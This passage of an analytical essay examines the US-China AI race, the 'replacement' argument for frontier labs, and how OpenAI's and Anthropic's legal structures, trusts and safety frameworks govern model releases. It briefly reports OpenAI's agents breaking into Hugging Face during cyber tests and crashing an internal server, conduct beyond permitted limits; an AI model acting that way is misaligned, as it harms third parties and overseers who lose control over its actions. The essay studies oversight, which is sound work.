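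The calculation is different for human survival. If China's project also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would leave a 2% risk (10% of 20%), so going ahead would make the disaster five times as likely. The two choices would be equally dangerous only if China's project had a 50% chance of escaping control. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction could still agree with the American leaders, but that conclusion would depend on values as well as risk.

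Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would be one in two, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who accept the argument from China may well put it that high.

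Expectations matter so much in an assurance game that talk of a race can help start one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race is titled *The most dangerous fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the chapter, argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critic objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another. But if China is in fact racing, softer language won't stop it, which is why Amodei argues that any agreement would need strict verification.

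### Is the American lead long enough to help?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to be more cautious. Amodei thinks slowing down for even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. According to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), he also wants democracies to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead over China. These aims are hard to reconcile if the lead is six months to a year, because even a one-year delay would use up the United States' entire lead.

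The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the mismatch is far worse. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

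Amodei replies in part that the lead can grow. He wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and on its use of American models to train its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast cited by Anthropic that Huawei's total computing capacity will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have stayed close anyway, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and data centers abroad. If they also rely on copying American models, slower American progress would slow China somewhat too, so a delay would reduce the lead by less than it seems.

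Ordinary safety precautions conflict only slightly with winning the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would change the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. Competition with China may justify refusing a long unilateral pause, but it hardly justifies skipping a few weeks of tests.

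A single company's lead is even shorter than its country's. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will be less than a month ahead when it most needs to stop and work on alignment.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say the company is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although it warns that such AI could escape human control and concentrate power. They also accuse it of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

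The signers are an unusual mix, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the Fields medallists Peter Scholze and James Maynard. Nate Soares, who opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin that people who disagree on almost everything can all see the danger when a company persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good" (*‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

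Such a wide coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic isn't confined to one camp. The signers disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, since some want AI to stop and others want it to go faster. A few also have rival interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

The statement also doesn't refute the replacement argument, because its signers don't claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Google, or that the world would be safer without it. A developer with a 10% risk of catastrophe is not safe, but in the model it can still lower the total risk. The charge of misleading branding is separate and would hold even if Anthropic's entry had done some good.

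Amodei had answered similar criticism from Calvin in October. He listed choices that he says cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, which he says Anthropic wanted to be stronger. He defended the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary flexibility. He also took responsibility for some mistakes, including the handling of a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

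### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

The replacement argument can fail even when everyone who uses it is sincere. Suppose five developers each believe that their own AI carries a 10% risk, that everyone else's carries 20%, and that they have a 30% chance of winning. At least four of them must be wrong about the risks, and their chances of winning add up to 150%. If each also adds 2 percentage points of risk through haste, each expects to lower the total risk by 1 point, which is 30% of the 10-point difference minus the 2 points added. But if all five AIs actually carry a 20% risk, each developer raises the total by 2 points.

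The industry's history looks uncomfortably like this. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and the two helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei later left OpenAI because, according to Lawfare, he feared that it didn't take the dangers seriously enough, and he co-founded Anthropic. Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Some of these founders may have been right about their rivals, but they all responded to a worrying competitor by starting another one.

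The belief is also convenient, because it allows a developer's staff to pursue the most exciting and best-paid course while thinking of it as a duty. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left in 2026, still believes that its leaders care deeply about the world. But he argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that this belief leads to trouble, because people who trust Anthropic more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. The analyst Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, similarly thinks that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety makes it feel free to pursue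 its business interests aggressively.

The belief could still be true, since Zarkesh is one former employee and a company that really was the most careful would feel the same temptation. But because of that temptation, a developer's confidence in itself is poor evidence for the gap between *R* and *r*. Outsiders' comparisons are better evidence, and so are predictions that a developer publishes in advance about what would persuade it to slow down or stop.

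A developer's efforts to end the race are also informative. Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says more bluntly, according to 观察者网, that if OpenAI and Anthropic think their models are dangerous, they can slow down by themselves. That is partly fair, though when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less. A developer that races reluctantly should be keen on rules that bind everyone, including rules that would make it lose the lead.

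In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that Anthropic passes this test. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He also objects to an industry designing its own regulation, however good its intentions. In November Amodei went further and proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, as well as a government power to block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. This is a substantial answer to Karpf, but only weeks earlier Calvin had complained that Anthropic's draft bill set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block such models.

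## Can a company's legal structure put the public first?

A developer's confidence that it will be careful is weak evidence that it will be, so some developers have tried to give the public a stronger assurance by writing restraint into their legal structure. Such a structure protects the public only if someone has the power to stop a dangerous release, can bear the consequences of stopping it, and does so when it matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have built unusual structures for this purpose, while Google, Meta and xAI leave release decisions mainly to the people who run or control them.

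### How much caution does the law allow?

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts uphold a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal conflict, even if it turned out badly. An ordinary company's board could therefore hold back a model for six months and defend the delay as protection against lawsuits and a ruined reputation.

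Directors of an ordinary company can't openly put another goal ahead of stockholders' value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist because the founders had adopted it to keep the site a community service rather than to benefit stockholders. Directors who sell control of a company must also seek the best price. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

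Directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to balance profit with other interests, which frees them from both limits. Under the Delaware statute, they satisfy this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. This standard allows them to hold back a risky product but doesn't require it. If tests leave a 1% chance that a new model will help someone cause a disaster, one board might delay the release for three months while another goes ahead at once. Each could show that it had studied the evidence and weighed all the interests, so a court might well uphold both decisions.

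Under the statute, owning shares also doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in this balancing, so a founder with $20bn of Anthropic stock can vote on a release date and still generally count as disinterested.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. A person whom a model harms may have other claims, but can't sue the directors for giving the public too little weight. In a private company, the stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2m are enough. At Anthropic's offer price, the listing lowered the requirement from about $30bn of stock to $2m, or about 24,000 shares. A small fund worried about safety could now afford the shares it needs to bring a case, though it would still have to persuade a court that the directors were careless, had a conflict of interest or were plainly unreasonable.

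The public purpose isn't permanent either. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to drop it with only its board's approval and a simple majority of stockholders' votes, unless its charter requires more. Experience with this structure is also limited. The listed public benefit corporations that Ortutay names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

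### OpenAI's nonprofit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's earlier structure was much stricter than a public benefit corporation. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the original nonprofit kept control, and its directors owed their duties to the mission. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to it, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's plans to change this structure. On paper, the board could stop any release and refuse to sell the most powerful system at all.

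The cap also weakened the incentive to race, because it made an overwhelming victory less valuable to investors. It had little effect on ordinary competition for customers, since a company has to do extraordinarily well before its investors earn a hundredfold return.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) says the directors reportedly acted partly out of concern about safety. But according to OpenAI, the law firm that investigated the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore much better evidence of who held power at OpenAI than of how a board would handle a dangerous model.

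Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft had invested about $13bn but had no vote on the board. It had enough power without one, because it could hire the whole staff and already had access to much of the technology. Many employees also stood to lose money, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to outside investors that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. Some were surely loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and nobody can say how much each motive mattered.

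Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they had no money of their own to lose. But if they had persisted, they would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to block the plan. Instead, they negotiated and allowed a revised version to proceed, subject to 20 conditions.

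| | Structure from 2019 | First proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the mission come before profit?** | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| **What does the nonprofit control?** | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| **Who governs AGI?** | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the same safety powers |
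| **What does the nonprofit receive?** | About 2% of the shares, and all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% of the shares | 26% of the shares, then worth $130bn, and possibly more later |

The most important condition is that on safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is a much stronger duty than balancing. In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of helping to cause a disaster, the directors couldn't lawfully count lost sales as a reason to release it. They could still argue that an early release serves the mission, for instance by bringing cures sooner or by keeping a less careful rival out of the lead.

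The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Every other nonprofit director also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so the directors supervising the company for the nonprofit were mostly supervising themselves.

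Other parts of the deal weaken the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain notes that the company's shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, so a director could lose the job for prioritizing the mission. The nonprofit, with 26% of the shares, couldn't block such a vote alone. The duty to put the mission first also doesn't expressly cover lobbying, which may affect safety as much as any single release.

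The nonprofit will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The concern is reasonable, but the effect is probably small, because a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of under 17% a year, and a few months' delay would rarely decide whether OpenAI reaches it. The 26% stake gives the nonprofit a more immediate reason to want the company to do well.

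Removing the profit caps gives investors a stronger reason to race. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* objects that the caps cost investors nothing unless OpenAI does spectacularly well, so a fight to remove them suggests investors now take that possibility seriously. OpenAI had told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the nonprofit's control. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times an investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money. OpenAI had raised tens of billions of dollars under the old structure, but many later investors had made their funding conditional on changing it.

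### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It sorted the 20 terms as follows:

| Rating | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit keeps its power to appoint directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
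| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety |
| Partial, uncertain or not yet due | 4 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board |

Many of the presumptions reflect a lack of public evidence. For example, OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the safety committee its powers, so nobody outside the company knows the exact terms.

The review's main reason for doubting that directors put the mission first is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company made a repair and restarted its cyber tests three days later. These look like bad safety decisions, but they don't show that directors weighed profit against the mission, because nobody has established that the directors knew about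 them. The review makes the same point about the safety committee, whose role in these events is unknown. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from Kolter, who testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. So the committee has used its power, which no other outside or semi-independent body at a leading developer is known to have done. Without the dates and lengths of the delays, though, one can't tell whether OpenAI gave up anything important by accepting them.

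The committee may also be too weak to catch problems the company doesn't report to it. Its members are part-time directors, and the review found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so his remark may be weaker evidence about oversight than it seems.

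The directors' independence is another weak point. OpenAI's terms require a majority of independent directors, but the company's own board decides who is independent. By Obsolete's count, four of the eight company directors plausibly don't qualify: Altman and three who run businesses with an interest in OpenAI's success. In July 2026, OpenAI added two more people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. As of September, it had not named the second nonprofit-only director it had to appoint by late October.

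Not For Private Gain's reviewers include people from Encode AI, an advocacy group that had fought the restructuring, so they had reason to look for faults. They rate only three terms as potentially broken, which makes the rest of the review more believable.

Musk also tried to hold OpenAI to its original purpose through a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, in which he accused its leaders of betraying the charitable purpose to which he had given money. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, but the verdict doesn't establish that the restructuring served the public. According to Obsolete, the judge had indicated earlier that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing (the right to bring the case). The attorneys general clearly had standing and chose to negotiate. They can still go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms they agreed on, which gives the public a stronger enforcer than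 it has at an ordinary public benefit corporation. But they are elected officials, one in a state where OpenAI is a large employer and the other in a state that earns a lot from company registrations, so politics will affect how strictly they enforce those terms.

### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic's structure relies on trustees to protect the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company, and it can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who drafted the arrangement explained that the trust would gain the power to choose a majority of the directors over time.

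By the autumn of 2026, the trust did not have that majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the seven board seats as of early October. The trust could fill four, but one had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive broke ties, so the stockholders' directors would usually have won a vote that divided the two groups.

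The stock market listing brought a new arrangement with five classes of shares, described in the company's prospectus and in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors, founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| **F** | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
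| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the directors who form a majority of the board | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| **N** | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote covers nearly everything that stockholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more shares can't dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away almost all their stock. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast these votes. If they can't agree, the votes follow those of the public stockholders. The founders' special share disappears once their jointly owned company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, but the trust's share doesn't expire. The trust may therefore become more powerful as founders leave.

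Anthropic tells investors that the trust "generally" elects a majority of the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four of the seven directors as the trust's. But Ortutay explains that although the trust nominates the fourth, appointing or removing that director also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The trust and the founders can therefore each count on three seats, and both must agree on the seventh.

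Suppose the trustees consider a new model too dangerous to release and Amodei disagrees. They can't order him to wait, because the trust has no direct power over releases. They could replace the three directors they elect freely with people who share their view, but they would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trustees couldn't remove that director without the committee's consent. The trust can make a release awkward, and its directors can decide the vote if the rest of the board is divided, but it probably can't stop a release that all the founders support.

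The structure's best feature is that the trustees themselves lose no money by objecting. It is less clear whether they would recognise the danger. The four serving trustees run or have run a health charity, a national security think tank, the Federal Reserve and a physics research group. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. People with those backgrounds may still be better than researchers at resisting a chief executive, provided that somebody independent gives them sound technical advice.

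### Can the founders and employees override the trust?

Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' conduct, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic hadn't explained how. Gioino reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors.

The listing moved this power towards the founders. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it. This better protects the trust from impatient shareholders, but it offers less protection if the founders themselves are in a hurry.

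Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in, for example, a fight over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

The employees' role here resembles that of OpenAI's employees in 2023, except that Anthropic's have a formal vote and far more money. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232bn, or about $44m each on average, though early employees own much more than recent ones. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost them about $2.3bn in total. They might still back the trustees, because many joined the company out of concern about AI's dangers. Those who have already sold some shares can also more easily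 give weight to concerns other than the share price.

A trust that the founders can dissolve may still influence them. Dissolving it during a safety dispute would humiliate a company that advertises the trust, and could drive away staff and customers, so the founders would probably prefer to persuade the board.

### What did the stock market listing change?

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the listing. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the company added them partly to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. If that causes a delay, public investors can complain or sell their shares, but they can't vote him or the other founders out.

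Shareholders can still put pressure on him through the share price, which affects the founders' wealth, staff pay and the company's cost of raising more money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was worth about $1.76tn at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1tn by late November. She also cites former employees who say the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Anthropic replies that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

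Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth about $70bn at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit. As with the OpenAI nonprofit's stake, a cautious decision that lowers the share price reduces the money available for good causes.

Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it must publish its accounts regularly and disclose important risks, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. Gadinis thinks this transparency could matter as much as the rest of the structure. But securities law protects investors, so it will mainly expose dangers to the public that could also cost investors money.

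New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension money, urged Anthropic to pause its listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic went ahead with the listing. In December, financial officials from five states asked index providers to delay adding Anthropic to their stock indexes, according to Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026). The providers were Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, and the officials cited the volatile trading that followed SpaceX's listing, according to Stan's *US state officials ask Nasdaq to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026).

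The states made their request to protect investors, and did not ask Anthropic to slow down. The request matters here because index funds buy whatever an index contains. Once Anthropic joins, millions of people saving for retirement will own a little of it without having chosen to, and their votes will have almost no influence on how it is run.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three American developers have no body like OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, and Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes in Meta. Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Founder control is common in technology and is weak evidence of how much a company cares about the public. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed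 in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. DeepMind's leaders had argued that a single corporation shouldn't control a technology as powerful as AI.

xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in May 2024, CNBC later reported. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public purpose. His company had exactly the kind of legal commitment that outsiders ask of AI developers, and was able to drop it without most of them noticing.

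Managers at any of these companies can delay a model. The table considers who else could do so.

| | Who besides the managers can stop a release? | What would they lose? | Have they done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The nonprofit's safety committee | Some of the value of the nonprofit's stake, and perhaps the staff's support | Yes, with two formal requests for delay |
| **Anthropic** | A majority of the board, which the trust can influence but not command | Trustees lose no money, but could lose the trust | Not as far as anyone has reported |
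| **Google** | The board, or Page and Brin through their votes | Part of their own fortunes | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| **Meta** | Nobody, if Zuckerberg objects | – | – |
| **xAI** | Nobody, if Musk objects | – | – |

OpenAI has the strongest formal check of the five, largely because two attorneys general insisted on it. Anthropic chose its structure freely. Its trustees are more independent of the business than most of OpenAI's directors, but they have less power over any particular model.

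One advantage of concentrated control is that it lets a chief executive slow down without risking his job. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and no shareholder could stop him, whereas a chief executive with a normal board might be fired. But the public then depends on the judgment of one person, who is also among those with the most to gain from winning.

### Do these structures drift towards profit?

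In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company can abandon its principles even if most of its owners want to keep them, which they call amoral drift. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it acts responsibly and $110 if it doesn't, and its shareholders would gladly give up the extra $10. They would vote for the company to act responsibly. Now suppose a buyer who plans to drop the principles offers $105 a share. Someone with 100 shares gains $500 by selling, and knows that one small sale will hardly affect whether the takeover succeeds. Nearly everyone reasons the same way, so the buyer gets the company.

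Anthropic's founders can block a takeover of this kind with their votes, and OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any sale. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the people who supply an AI company's money and talent can pull it towards profit even without formal control, because the company depends on them. Events at OpenAI fit this well. The staff and Microsoft defeated the nonprofit's board in 2023, and investors later helped end the profit caps. The theory has an obvious gap, though, because researchers who are hard to replace can also threaten to leave over safety.

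Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose work Gioino describes, think that mission guardians can be counterproductive. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the distributor permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

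Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's attempt to remove Altman failed and led most of the directors who had opposed him to leave. He may be right that safety suffered, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to study, including Anthropic, whose trust hasn't yet faced a serious dispute.

They prefer Anthropic's design because its trustees know they can lose their power. Before the listing, Fried predicted that trustees would push the company in a certain direction but back off if investors strongly objected. This makes the arrangement workable for investors, but for the public it means the trust is likely to give way when the most money is at stake, unless the founders take its side.

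Guardians could be stronger if their opponents couldn't escape restrictions by leaving. OpenAI's staff could defy the board in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them all and let them continue their work. If every developer had to meet the same safety rules, moving to a rival wouldn't have freed them from the restrictions, although it could still have brought Altman back. People who leave to start their own companies can also choose a simpler structure. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, have both since founded AI companies. Fried and Reiter note that neither gave guardians the power to overrule investors.

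## What do safety frameworks allow when rivals are less careful?

Directors or trustees who want to hold back a model are in a stronger position if the company has already promised in writing to do so. Developers make their most detailed promises of this kind in their safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. A developer gives up little by keeping such a promise while every rival is equally careful. It gives up much more when a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards and starts winning customers with it. Several frameworks therefore include a competitor clause, which makes the developer's duties depend on its rivals' conduct.

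### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with safeguards for increasingly capable models. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception, which widened over time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the policy's versions for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.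 If it did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

The 2023 exception was for a bad actor, while the 2024 one covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's promise to pause had therefore depended on what rivals did for well over a year before the company dropped it. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

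Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic kept its existing protections, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned several stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add the stronger ones only if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would work almost identically if everyone knew exactly how careful everyone else was. Nobody does, so the change matters a lot, because Anthropic now defaults to the weaker safeguards when it is unsure about a rival.

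### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no company can get the result it wants by acting alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

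Kaplan's reason is about rivals' speed, while the policy's is about their weak protections. A rival that was fast but careful would take Anthropic's customers without making the world much more dangerous. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". If it had, the 2024 exception would already have covered it. So the fear of careless rivals doesn't explain much of the change by itself.

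In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives a better reason, which is that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards on its own. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security would have to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

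Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies ended.

Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a ruinous pause. The criticism is fair, but it also implies that commercial pressure could distort how the company interprets its own tests, and Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

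### What Appendix A requires

Appendix A of Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) contains the remaining duties to delay and applies in three situations. A "highly capable" model here means, roughly, one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
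| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table doesn't cover a close race against one careless competitor. Anthropic has no duty to delay in such a race, even though that is when a promise to pause would matter most.

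The duty to match careful competitors is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence that every one of them is careful. A single secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of showing convincingly that it is careful, the probability that all five would do so is only 33%.

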